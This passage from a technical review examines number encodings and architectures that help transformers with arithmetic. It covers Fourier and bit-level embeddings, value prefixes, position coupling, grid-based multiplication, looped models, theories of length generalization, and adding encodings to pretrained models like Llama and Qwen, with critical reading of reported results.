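But the circles mix digits together. On the circle with period 100, the angle of 653 is 190.8°, which is 180° for the 5 plus 10.8° for the 3. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network therefore has to work in four stages: separate the digits, combine them as in the formula, carry, and convert the result back into angles. They also consider multiplying the mixed angles before separating the digits, but this takes at least as much work and magnifies rounding errors.

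They add a proof that every circle of the answer depends on a large share of the circles of both inputs, which is too strong a claim for whole numbers. The last digit of 653 × 49 depends only on 3 and 9, so the answer's first circle depends only on the first circle of each input, though higher circles depend on more. The broader argument is also about difficulty rather than impossibility, since a network can learn all four stages if the numbers are short enough, as FoNE's results on short products confirm.

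Circles that encode a number's logarithm turn multiplication into a rotation, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, but addition then has no simple rule. Kreitner and colleagues tried and failed to build a model that encodes both the number and its logarithm and chooses between the two codes.

*Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee) uses prime numbers as periods, which can help with the narrower task of arithmetic in which only the remainder after a division matters. The remainder of a product after division by 7 depends only on the remainders of the two factors, so a single circle with period 7 is enough to work it out. These codes also repeat, every 1,001 numbers if the periods are 7, 11 and 13.

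An embedding that learns its code from data also handles multiplication less well than addition. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* reports that its vectors preserve the algebraic properties of addition well, but preserve those of multiplication with only 53% to 73% accuracy.

### BitTokens: the bits of a floating-point number

BitTokens uses the format in which most computers store decimal numbers, the 64-bit version of the IEEE 754 standard. The format writes a number in binary scientific notation:

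v = (−1)^s × 1.b₁b₂…b₅₂ × 2^(E − 1023)

One bit, s, gives the sign, eleven bits give the exponent E, and the remaining 52 give the binary digits after the point. In binary, 372 is 101110100, or 1.011101 × 2⁸. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 8 + 1023 = 1031, and its last 52 bits are 011101 followed by zeros.

Each bit becomes one entry of the vector, with −1 for 0 and +1 for 1. The vector also contains the 64 bits of the number's reciprocal, 1/x, which makes division easier to learn. The program adds this vector to the placeholder's embedding. For the output, a linear layer predicts the probability that each bit is 1, and the program sets the bit to 1 if that probability is above 0.5.

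Training scores each bit separately, which is why Kreitner and colleagues concede that the code is not strictly continuous. If the correct answer is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while an answer of 3 (0011) gets only one wrong. The loss is therefore larger for 8 than for 3, even though 8 is closer to 7.

Each bit has its own entry, so a network can multiply two numbers without first separating mixed digits. It adds the exponents, multiplies the binary digits with carrying, and works out the sign. Addition is less direct than with circles because the network must first line up numbers that have different exponents.

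Numbers in this format don't wrap around as they do in FoNE. The codes for 1372 and 372 differ because their exponents are 10 and 8, and the format reaches about 1.8 × 10^308. But it keeps only 15 to 17 significant decimal digits, so above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, some neighbouring whole numbers share a code. The numbers in the 60-digit sums that Nogueira and colleagues gave T5 would lose most of their digits when encoded.

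### Results by operation

Kreitner and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from random weights on ordinary text and 30 million examples per task. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from 10^−14 to 10^15. They scaled xVal's inputs logarithmically to fit this range, and gave FoNE 17 circles for the digits before the decimal point and 32 for those after it.

A single model had to learn addition (including subtraction), multiplication, division and three kinds of comparison, such as sorting a list. With BitTokens, it was nearly perfect on all of them. With FoNE, it learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, and with xVal it did poorly on everything. Single-digit tokens worked better than tokens of up to three digits but worse than BitTokens. The models that used BitTokens predicted ordinary text as well as the others.

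FoNE's weakness here doesn't contradict its perfect score on short products, because multiplying two long numbers involves far more digit pairs. The test also favoured BitTokens, because Kreitner and colleagues chose only numbers that the 64-bit format can hold exactly, so the format's precision limit was never tested.

Kreitner and colleagues trained separate models for three harder tasks, which need several operations in a row. The models had trouble with powers and standard deviations whichever encoding they used. On averages, the two encodings with several tokens per number did better than all the single-number embeddings. The researchers suggest that writing an answer over several steps gives a model more computation and lets it build on the digits it has already written. A single-number embedding has to contain the finished answer after one step.

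The training and test numbers came from the same range, so these are again interpolation results. That range uses fewer than 100 of the 2,046 exponents the format allows for ordinary numbers. BitTokens can encode 10^200, but the experiments don't show whether a network trained on this range can double that number.

### A value vector in front of the digits

The value-aware prefix of Dutulescu and colleagues adds a vector for a number's value and keeps the usual digit tokens. In "they have 14 apples", a prefix token comes before the digits 1 and 4. A small network f computes the prefix's embedding from the number, so the embedding here is f(14) rather than a fixed vector.

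They tried two versions of f. One receives the digits in a list of fixed length, with room for 18 digits before the decimal point. The other is a recurrent network, which reads the digits one at a time and accepts numbers of any length. Both also receive the sign, the number of digits and the number of decimal places.

When the model writes an answer, f(x) is unavailable because x is not yet known. The model instead estimates the vector from its internal state h, using a learned function proj(h), and then writes the digits as ordinary tokens. No program has to convert the vector back into a number, so the answer can be exact even if the estimate is rough.

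Training needs three losses because of this difference. If the model always received the true f(x) before writing an answer, it could learn to read the answer from the prefix, which it can't do in use. The total loss is:

L = L_true + L_estimate + 0.5 · (1 − cos(proj(h), f(x)))

The first term measures errors in the text when the prefix holds the true vector, and the second measures them when the prefix holds the model's estimate. The third rewards an estimate that points in the same direction as the true vector. The model processes every training example twice, which doubles the computation needed for training.

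Dutulescu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models from random weights on 38 tasks from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, with numbers of up to seven digits. Average exact match was 0.687 with plain digits, 0.633 with NumeroLogic's digit counts, 0.720 with the fixed-length prefix and 0.724 with the recurrent prefix. The table shows the results for each operation.

| Operation | Plain digits | NumeroLogic | Recurrent prefix |
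|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.660 | 0.533 | 0.682 |
| Subtraction | 0.772 | 0.563 | 0.788 |
| Multiplication | 0.245 | 0.545 | 0.367 |
| Division, answer as a fraction | 0.464 | 0.312 | 0.646 |
| Division, whole-number answer | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.709 |
| Remainder of a division | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.051 |

The prefix helped most with fractions and multiplication, though NumeroLogic was much better at multiplication. Addition improved by only two percentage points. These averages cover fractions and scientific notation as well as whole numbers, so they can't be compared with the near-perfect addition scores in other experiments.

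The recurrent prefix's advantage over plain digits shrank as numbers got longer, from 5.9 percentage points for four-digit numbers to 4.3 for five, 3.4 for six and 2.9 for seven, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe the gains as particularly robust for larger numbers. They also suggest that the recurrent version may generalise better across lengths. It can produce a vector for an eight-digit number, but they did not test the model on numbers longer than the seven digits it was trained on.

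## Carries, multiplication and what aligned digits leave unsolved

Place markers and shared position IDs help a model find the digits that belong in the same column, but the model still has to calculate with them. For addition problems, the remaining difficulty is the carry. Multiplication also requires carries, and each column has more digit products to add up as the numbers get longer.

### A carry through the whole number

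The sum 999…9 + 1 is the extreme case for carrying. The units column produces a carry, and every other column passes it on because its digits sum to 9. If the 1 is replaced with a 0, no column carries, so a single digit at the right-hand end changes every digit of the answer.

A model that writes the top digit first has to determine whether a carry reaches the top before it writes anything. One way is to search from the top for the first column whose digits don't sum to 9. If they sum to 10 or more, a carry reaches the top, and if they sum to 8 or less, it doesn't. In 999…9 + 1, the search runs to the units column, so when the numbers are longer than those in training, the search is also longer than any the model needed in training.

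A model that writes the units first doesn't need this search. In the units column, 9 + 1 gives 0 and a carry. Every later column adds 9 + 0 + 1, which again gives 0 and a carry, and the last carry becomes the leading 1. Each step is the same whether the number has 5 digits or 500. This fits the earlier results of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, in which models with index letters extended to long carry chains much more readily when the models wrote the units first.

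Random decimal sums rarely test whether a model can carry through several columns in a row. A column passes on an incoming carry when its two digits sum to 9, which happens only a tenth of the time, so about 4% of random 100-digit sums contain a carry that passes through three or more consecutive columns. Binary addition is a harder test because a column passes on a carry whenever exactly one of its two bits is 1, which happens half the time. A random 100-bit sum has about three such chains on average.

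### Adding many numbers

Each extra number in a sum adds a digit to every column. With eleven numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on eleven digits, and a carry can be as large as 10. Cho and colleagues found that a model that had learned such sums without writing any steps attended to all eleven digits at once. A longer list of numbers would therefore require an attention pattern the model had never used.

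The solution in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* combines position coupling with the reversed running totals described earlier, as in 057+048+096=000→750→501→102. Each token gets two position IDs. One marks the digit's place, as before, and the other links each number to the running total it is added to.

| Number | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
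|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ID | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To write 102, the model adds 096 and 501, which share the ID 3. It now adds only two numbers at each step, however long the list is.

The training examples had 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and the tests went up to 30 numbers with 30 digits each. A model with two layers and two attention heads per layer had a median accuracy of at least 90% on every combination of length and count. In the largest problems, the model has to write 1,023 tokens without an error, so 90% accuracy corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per token. A larger model, with six layers and eight heads per layer, scored at least 67.8% throughout.

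The written steps and the shared IDs both mattered. None of the position signals tested worked outside the training range without written steps. Models that wrote out the steps but had no shared IDs could barely handle 13 numbers of 12 digits each.

### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplying two n-digit numbers requires adding up to n products of digits in a single column, and each product can be as large as 81. The largest carry therefore grows with n, reaching 9n − 1 for 99…9 × 99…9. Adding two numbers involves only two digits per column and a carry of at most 1.

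| Digits in each number | Products in the fullest column | Products in total | Largest carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 89 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 899 |

Multiplying 10-digit factors never produces a carry above 89, but longer factors can. A model trained only on 10-digit factors therefore faces new calculations within each column, and aligning the digits perfectly doesn't help with those. Position coupling alone avoided the problem only because one factor always had two digits.

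Cho and colleagues broke multiplication into smaller steps as well. The model first multiplies one factor by each digit of the other, then adds the results with running totals. For 37 × 925 = 34225, it writes:

37*925=581+470+333=58100→52900→52243

The numbers after the first equals sign are the products of 37 with 5, 2 and 9 (185, 074 and 333), written in reverse. The running totals are 185, 925 and 34225. This format needs three position IDs. One marks digit places in 37 and in the three products, one links each digit of 925 to its product, and one marks digit places in the final sum, where each product is shifted one place further than the last.

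After training on factors of up to 10 digits, the model had a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when multiplying factors of up to 20 and 15 digits. Models that used the same written steps but other position signals got no further than about 12 by 12 digits. Cho and colleagues describe their results on both addition and multiplication as roughly two to three times the trained length. That fits addition, where both the length and the number of operands tripled, but in multiplication one factor reached twice the trained length and the other one and a half times.

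This method requires a person to know the school procedure, turn it into a text format, and define IDs that point to the right digits at every step. The model learns to carry out the procedure on longer numbers than it was trained on, but it doesn't have to discover it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the method only suits tasks with a well-defined structure, and that designing the steps and IDs relies on intuition.

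### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication seems to require links between distant digits only because models receive the digits in a single line. Wei instead proposes a grid for binary numbers, where the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bits a_i and b_j, counting bits from the units place.

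At each step, every product outside the left-hand column moves one row down and one column to the left. Products with the same place value therefore end up in the same cell of the left-hand column. Carries move down that column one row per step. The table shows the left-hand column for 3 × 3 = 9, or 11 × 11 = 1001 in binary.

| Step | Units | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
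| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A cell passes on its carry at every step instead of first collecting all its products. Under these rules its value never exceeds 3, however long the numbers are. Short examples can therefore cover every local situation that occurs in long ones.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton with 321 parameters to multiply numbers of 2 to 6 bits. This small network calculates each cell's next value from the cell and its immediate neighbours, and repeats this until nothing changes. It multiplied every test pair correctly, including 50 random pairs of 4,096-bit numbers, which have more than 1,200 decimal digits and are 683 times as long as the longest training numbers. Training succeeded with all ten random seeds.

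The layout alone was not enough. Transformers with and without position signals, and the recurrent model Mamba, also learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same grid layout. But their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the step on larger grids.

Wei's design leaves the network much less to learn than ordinary multiplication does. Before the network starts, a program calculates all the digit products and puts them in place. Training supplies the correct next grid for many intermediate states, and an extra input indicates whether each value is odd or even. The network only has to learn to move numbers, add them and carry. Wei tested only binary numbers and notes that decimal ones may need a more complex encoding, because their digit products range from 0 to 81.

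Wei calls the long-range dependency a "mirage", and whether this result supports that depends on how one defines the term. The top digit of a product still depends on the lowest digits of both factors. On the grid, that information travels one cell at a time, so the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, reaching 4,106 for 4,096 bits. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps for longer numbers unless it writes the steps out.

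### A state that carries the 1

Another option is to give the transformer a small memory that it updates as it reads. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, adds a state vector h, which changes with each token x_t:

h_t = M(x_t) · h_(t−1)

Each kind of token has its own learned matrix M. In addition, the state only has to record whether there is a carry, and each column does one of three things to it:

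| Digits in the column sum to | Effect on the carry |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | Sets it to 0 |
| 9 | Leaves it unchanged |
| 10 or more | Sets it to 1 |

In 999 + 001, the units column sets the carry to 1 and the other two columns leave it unchanged. A column that leaves the carry unchanged corresponds to the identity matrix, so a carry can cross any number of columns without fading. The computer can also multiply the matrices of neighbouring columns in parallel, which avoids the slow column-by-column processing of older recurrent networks.

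Mohri's model added 1,000-digit numbers with 100% exact-match accuracy, while a standard transformer's accuracy had fallen to zero by 100 digits. Mohri gives the training length as 20 digits in one place and 10 to 40 in another, so the 1,000-digit numbers had either 50 or 25 times as many digits as the longest training numbers.

The standard transformer is a weak baseline. It used ordinary learned position vectors, so its failure beyond the training range was expected. The experiment doesn't show whether the new design is better than Abacus embeddings or position coupling.

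The design also builds in knowledge of the task. The model adds digit by digit, which apparently means it receives both digits of a column together and does not have to learn to align them. Mohri turned off the position embeddings and chose a type of matrix that suits switching between a few distinct states. A fixed set of carry states is enough for addition at any length but would not be enough for multiplication, where the largest carry grows with the numbers.

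### Looped models that learn when to stop

Looped transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so they can take more steps for longer numbers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to try this on addition. No known program in the restricted language designed by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues can do ordinary addition on its own, but repeating a program written in that language enough times can.

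Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, examined how the number of loops in training affects performance on longer sums. A model always trained with one loop per bit may come to depend on stopping at that point, so they tried varying the loop count at random, and also trained a small component to choose when to stop. They trained three-layer blocks on binary numbers of fewer than 20 bits and tested them on 20 to 60 bits, with 32 runs for each method.

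| Loops in training | Accuracy at the best loop count | Accuracy with own stopping rule | Spread between runs | At least 90% up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points | 25 bits |
| One per bit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points | 20 bits |
| One per bit, plus or minus up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points | 25 bits |
| Learned stopping | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points | 30 bits |

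The "best loop count" is chosen using the correct answer, so it measures whether the model reaches that answer at any loop. The spread and the 90% limit also refer to this measure. Learned stopping gave the best results on addition and made the runs much more alike. On a copying task it also made the runs more alike, but they were less accurate than with one loop per symbol. Similar results across runs therefore don't mean the model has found a method that works on longer inputs.

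These models had fewer built-in aids than the others in this section. They had no position embeddings or column IDs, and the design mainly added repeated steps. Even when they learned when to stop, they were accurate only up to about one and a half times the trained length. The earlier looped models with Abacus embeddings did far better on decimal sums. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that extra steps are of limited use to a model that can't align the digits.

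Other architectural changes have also had limited success on binary addition. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports that transformers with improved position encodings, stack-like memory or recurrent parts scored at most 64.5% on one benchmark of longer inputs.

### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs

Researchers have proposed several theories about which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and then solve on longer ones. The most developed theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count how many earlier tokens meet a condition, add such counts and compare them. To check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a program counts each digit and compares the two counts, and the same program works for strings of any length.

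*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that models should generalize to longer inputs on tasks with such a program, even without position embeddings. If the program also depends on positions, the model needs position embeddings, and the program can use only certain positional relations, such as "the token three places back" or "every second position".

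Addition written as ordinary text doesn't fit these rules, because the distance between matching digits grows with the numbers. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) says that C-RASP with positions explains why this task is difficult. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* proves a related limit, which is that attention based only on distance can't keep finding a token whose distance grows if one distance always gets the highest score. Giving matching digits the same column ID avoids the problem.

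*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the C-RASP guarantees assume an idealised learner that trains on longer and longer inputs and settles on a single algorithm. The guarantees don't establish how long the training numbers must be, or whether a particular training run will succeed.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* studies how long training examples must be for simplified transformers without position embeddings to handle longer inputs. Below a certain training length, its theorem guarantees nothing about longer inputs. Just above that length, the number of examples required can be enormous, and making the examples longer can help far more than adding new ones. Similarly, with index letters, raising the longest training numbers from 10 to 40 digits had a large effect. However, the theorem doesn't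 seem to apply to addition, because it covers only models whose internal state never returns to an earlier value, and a carry can switch on and off many times.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider what share of a model's possible parameter settings solve a task perfectly at a given length. For returning the first symbol of a string, that share stays roughly constant as the string gets longer, and trained models were 100% accurate at about ten times the training length. For returning the symbol at a requested position, the share shrinks with the cube of the length, and accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A redesigned model, for which the share shrinks only in proportion to the length, reached 85%. They did not analyse addition, which involves finding digits by position.

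### Tests of the theories on binary addition

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with experimental results on a common set of tasks. The table shows each theory's prediction for binary addition, and how many of its predictions across all tasks matched the results on longer inputs.

| Theory | What it assumes or measures | Binary addition | Correct on longer inputs |
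|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention selects a single token | Hard | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that can count | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens | Hard | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging messages in a few rounds | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | Hard | 8 of 16 |
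| Sensitivity | How often changing one input bit changes the output | Unclear | 5 of 6 |

In their text, the researchers list the sensitivity theory among those that predict addition is hard, but in their summary table they mark addition as easy under that theory.

Circuit theory predicts that addition should be easy because a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A column receives a carry if some lower column produces one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check all the possible starting columns in parallel, so longer numbers need a wider circuit but not a deeper one. A solution of fixed depth therefore exists, though training may not find it.

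Binary addition was hard in all three experiments. Small transformers could learn it only for short numbers, even when the training and test numbers had the same length. Models trained on 8- to 32-bit numbers did not generalize to 256-bit numbers with any of the nine position signals or three model sizes tested. Four pretrained language models also failed at 128 bits when answering without reasoning first, and GPT-5 still failed with reasoning turned on.

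C-RASP had the best record, but a rule that called every task hard would have got 10 of the 16 right, because 10 turned out to be hard on longer inputs. C-RASP's prediction about addition may also be right for the wrong reason. When training and test lengths were equal, accuracy on longer numbers improved with more data and varied widely between random seeds. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the obstacle is in learning rather than in what a transformer can represent.

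The "hard" grade applies to a demanding form of addition, in which the model received one whole number after the other and wrote the top bit first. The models in the test of longer inputs trained on only 8,192 examples, compared with a million or more in the main experiments with position coupling and Abacus embeddings. None of the nine position signals gave matching digits the same ID, and the researchers point to earlier successes with position embeddings that do.

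## Adding number encodings to pretrained models

Most of the encodings in earlier sections worked in small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic. The researchers chose the tokens, the position signal and the output component before training, so every weight adapted to those choices. A pretrained language model has already adapted to a different vocabulary and set of embeddings, and its output layer can score only the tokens in that vocabulary.

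Different number encodings cause different problems when added to a pretrained model. A place marker added as a new token starts with an untrained vector. A column ID adds something to each digit's embedding that the model's layers did not receive in pretraining. A single-number embedding needs a new component to turn the output vector into a number, and the model has to learn when to use it. Splitting numbers differently can cause problems even when all the tokens already exist. Llama 3 has tokens for 3, 7 and 2, but in its training data they mostly appeared as one-digit numbers or as the leftover digit of a longer number, and it learned to read 372 as a single token.

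In the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) calls this the "Pretrained-Model Constraint" and lists Abacus embeddings among the methods that require training from scratch, but cites no failed attempt to add them later. Two groups tried to add encodings to pretrained models, with different results.

### How deployed models split numbers

Developers decide before pretraining how to split numbers into tokens. The table combines descriptions from Dutulescu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Singh and Strouse, and the Trinity Large report.

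| Models | Tokens | 31415926 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Irregular, from byte pair encoding | Depends on which digit strings were common |
| PaLM, early Llama models, Qwen | One digit | 3 1 4 1 5 9 2 6 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's open models, Llama 3 | Up to three digits, grouped from the left | 314 159 26 |
| Trinity Large | Up to three digits, grouped from the right | 31 415 926 |

Grouping digits from the left also makes it harder to add components that depend on place value, such as the built-in calculator that *IGC* (2025) adds to Llama 3.1 8B. The calculator works with numbers aligned at their left ends, where the fourth digit is always in the second token, and an extra step shifts each number to its correct magnitude.

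Three-digit tokens also affect how a model learns to represent numbers. When a model adds long numbers, each answer token is, apart from carries, the sum of two numbers modulo 1000. Fu and colleagues found that this pushes models trained on addition towards circular codes, and that whether such codes appear depends on the tokenizer. Giving circular encodings to a model with three-digit tokens may therefore partly duplicate codes it already has.

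One-digit tokens seem to work better for arithmetic than longer ones. Yang and colleagues trained models with 0.9 billion parameters on numbers of up to eight digits, using tokens of one, two or three digits grouped from the right. One-digit tokens gave the best results within and beyond the training range, even though the longer tokens also lined up by place value. The longer tokens did better in a model with 3 billion parameters than in the smaller ones, but they still did not outperform single digits.

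Ni attributes some differences between newer closed models to their tokenizers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accurately compared much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. But Ni doesn't document how any of these models splits numbers, so this explanation is a guess.

### Replacing parts of Llama 3.1

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all 41 tasks of their Number Cookbook benchmark at once. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After only 800 training steps on ordinary numbers, the model did much better on many tasks and matched or beat GPT-4o on several, including adding decimals. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had lacked varied training with numbers more than capacity.

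They then repeated the fine-tuning with changes that had helped small models. The table gives exact-match accuracy on whole-number addition.

| Version | 1–4 digits | 5–8 digits | 9–14 digits | 15–20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned, nothing else changed | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| One-digit tokens | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| One-digit tokens, reversed numbers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
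| No position signal | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No position signal, one-digit tokens, reversed numbers | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| The same with zero-padding | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On sums with five to eight digits, the version with one-digit tokens got 59% right, compared with 38% for the original model, and plain fine-tuning did better than both. Yang and colleagues' claim that none of the changed versions outperformed either plain fine-tuning or the original model is therefore too strong about the original. Reversing the numbers, which helps small models a lot, more than halved the one-digit version's accuracy on the shortest sums.

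The reason to try removing Llama's position signal, RoPE, came from small models that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on numbers of up to eight digits. In those models, RoPE encouraged a shortcut that depended on the length of the numbers. Models without a position signal generalised better to longer numbers, as did models with ALiBi, a signal that weakens attention between distant tokens. However, models with RoPE learned fastest. After training on a million examples, they got 97% of digits right in eight-digit sums, compared with 78% without a signal and 23% with ALiBi. A pretrained RoPE model therefore has a signal that suits familiar lengths better than unfamiliar ones, but its layers depend on that signal.

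All of these changes removed something the model had learned to use, and none gave matching digits a shared column ID. The experiments cover only one model and one fairly light form of fine-tuning. They show that replacing an encoding can hurt performance, but they don't test whether adding one alongside the old encoding would work.

Some encodings don't even transfer between small models. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model with 100 million parameters learned reversed addition with up to eight digits and got 80% of ten-digit sums right. With index letters added, it got 6% right. They suspect the letters help only when training covers a wide range of lengths, as in the experiments that went from 40 digits to 100.

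### Four versions of the same sum

Barman and colleagues tried additions as well as replacements. Each model trained on 50,000 generated sums, with another 5,000 for validation, and all of its weights could change. The tests used 2,000 sums for each range of lengths, and the scores are averages over three random initialisations. For 372 + 158 = 530, the four versions work as follows:

- In the plain version, the model reads and writes ordinary text.
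- The column-state decoder replaces each number in the text with a special token, whose vector comes from the number's value. A separate decoder has access to the digits in columns, (2, 7, 3) and (8, 5, 1), and writes 0, 3, 5, starting with the units.
- The version with added features keeps the digit tokens and adds a vector for the number's value to each of them.
- The Abacus-style version gives each digit an ID for its column.

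The value vectors combine FoNE-style circles with the number's logarithm and its sign. The added-features version changes a token's embedding e to

e′ = e + g · num(x)

where num(x) is the vector for the whole number x, and g is a learned weight that controls how much of it to add. Every token of 372 receives the same extra vector. During training, the model also has to predict which column a digit belongs to, how long the answer is, and where carries occur. The experiments don't separate the effect of these extra tasks from the effect of the features.

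The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, with the plain version's score before each arrow and the changed version's score after it. "Limit" is the largest number of digits in training.

| Model | Limit | Changed version | Up to the limit | 1–2 digits more | 3–4 digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | Column-state | 30.18 → 99.50 | 0.00 → 58.34 | 0.00 → 1.36 |
| OPT-125M | 6 | Column-state | 36.42 → 100.00 | 0.00 → 58.96 | 0.00 → 1.47 |
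| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Column-state | 94.67 → 99.30 | 15.85 → 59.27 | 0.00 → 1.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | Added features | 94.44 → 97.69 | 0.10 → 26.65 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Added features | 76.12 → 98.50 | 0.00 → 73.40 | 0.00 → 10.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Abacus-style | 76.12 → 91.80 | 0.00 → 72.85 | 0.00 → 34.20 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | Added features | 98.60 → 99.11 | 13.60 → 33.55 | 2.29 → 8.18 |

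Every added encoding improved accuracy inside and beyond the training range. Ni's constraint therefore does not always hold, at least for models of this size. Ni also estimates that giving a pretrained model xVal's input and output components would take about as much compute as pretraining. The column-state decoder replaces the same two components and learned short addition from 50,000 examples. However, Barman and colleagues tested the changed models only on addition, so they may have missed a decline in performance on ordinary text.

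With Qwen3-0.6B, the added features gave the highest accuracy up to 20 digits, and the two encodings were about equal at 21 and 22. At 23 and 24 digits, the Abacus-style version got more than three times as many sums right as the added features did. Its accuracy still fell faster than a constant error rate per digit would explain, since that would have left more than 80% of the longest sums correct.

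Some of these differences are uncertain because there were only three runs per version and no reported spread. In earlier work on index letters, runs that differed only in their starting weights scored anywhere from almost zero to near-perfect on long numbers.

### Columns that training may have missed

Before blaming the networks for failing to extend addition, it is worth checking whether the encodings themselves extended to the longer numbers.

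The value vectors use circles with periods from 10⁻³ to 10¹² by default. The four circles with periods up to 1 can't distinguish whole numbers, because every whole number completes whole turns on them. The other twelve cover only the last twelve digits, so two 20-digit numbers that end in the same twelve digits get identical circle codes. The logarithm hardly helps to tell them apart, since near 5 × 10¹⁹, raising the thirteenth digit from the right by one changes the logarithm by less than 0.00000001.

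In the sums given to Qwen3-0.6B, the upper digits therefore reached the model only as ordinary text, with the usual position signal. This was also true of the 20-digit sums in training, which the model did well on. The 23-digit sums also produced no new angles on the circles, because the training numbers had already covered every circle in full. The missing periods can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, but they limit what it shows, because for every digit above the twelfth the experiment tested a plain text model with some extra training tasks rather than a model with circles for every place.

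Rounding could also cause a problem. A 64-bit floating-point number can't hold all the digits of a 20-digit integer, so if the program calculated the angles in that format, it would have lost the last three or four digits before placing the number on the circles. Barman and colleagues don't specify how the program calculated the angles.

The column-state models worked with numbers of at most ten digits, so the largest period did not limit them. But each column also has its own position embedding, and a decoder trained on numbers of up to six digits never sees the seventh to tenth columns of the inputs. Three quite different language models reached almost the same accuracy with this decoder, 58% to 59% at seven and eight digits and about 1.4% at nine and ten, which suggests that the limit comes from the decoder.

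The original Abacus embeddings start each batch's column IDs at a random number, so that short sums also train the vectors that long sums need. Barman and colleagues don't mention random starts for their Abacus-style version. Without them, 20-digit training numbers would use IDs 1 to 20, with 21 appearing only in answers that have a final carry, and a 24-digit sum would depend on several untrained vectors. A score of 72.85% at 21 and 22 digits would be surprisingly good under those conditions. Qwen3's existing position signal may have helped, or training may have covered more IDs than the description suggests.

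In the original experiments with Abacus embeddings, models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add numbers of up to 120 digits with at least 95% accuracy. Those experiments used 20 million sums, 400 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B received, and wrote all numbers in reverse. Barman and colleagues don't give the digit order of their Abacus-style version. The order matters because, when the highest digit comes first, the right column ID depends on the length of an answer the model hasn't finished writing. The drop at 23 digits is therefore the result of one small experiment, and a longer training run with random starts might handle much longer numbers.

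Llama-3.2-1B had a different disadvantage. Fifteen digits fill exactly five of its three-digit tokens, so a sixteenth digit needs a sixth token, which appeared in training only when a final carry made the answer longer.

### When the last digit of the sum is readable

Barman and colleagues also tested whether better information inside the model was enough for longer addition. They gave two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. They then fitted linear probes to each model's vectors at the last token of each number and at the point where the answer begins. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent on the held-out quarter of the pairs.

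| Quantity | Guessing | Plain | Added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 10 | 87.0 | 99.6 |
| Last digit of the second number | 10 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 50 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Remainder of the sum after division by 5 | 20 | 25.4 | 95.8 |
| Last digit of the sum | 10 | 12.7 | 84.8 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 1 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

With the added features, the last digit of the sum went from barely readable to mostly readable, but the model got only 26.65% of sums with 16 and 17 digits right and almost none with 18 and 19. Barman and colleagues conclude that access to numerical information isn't enough to extend addition to longer numbers.

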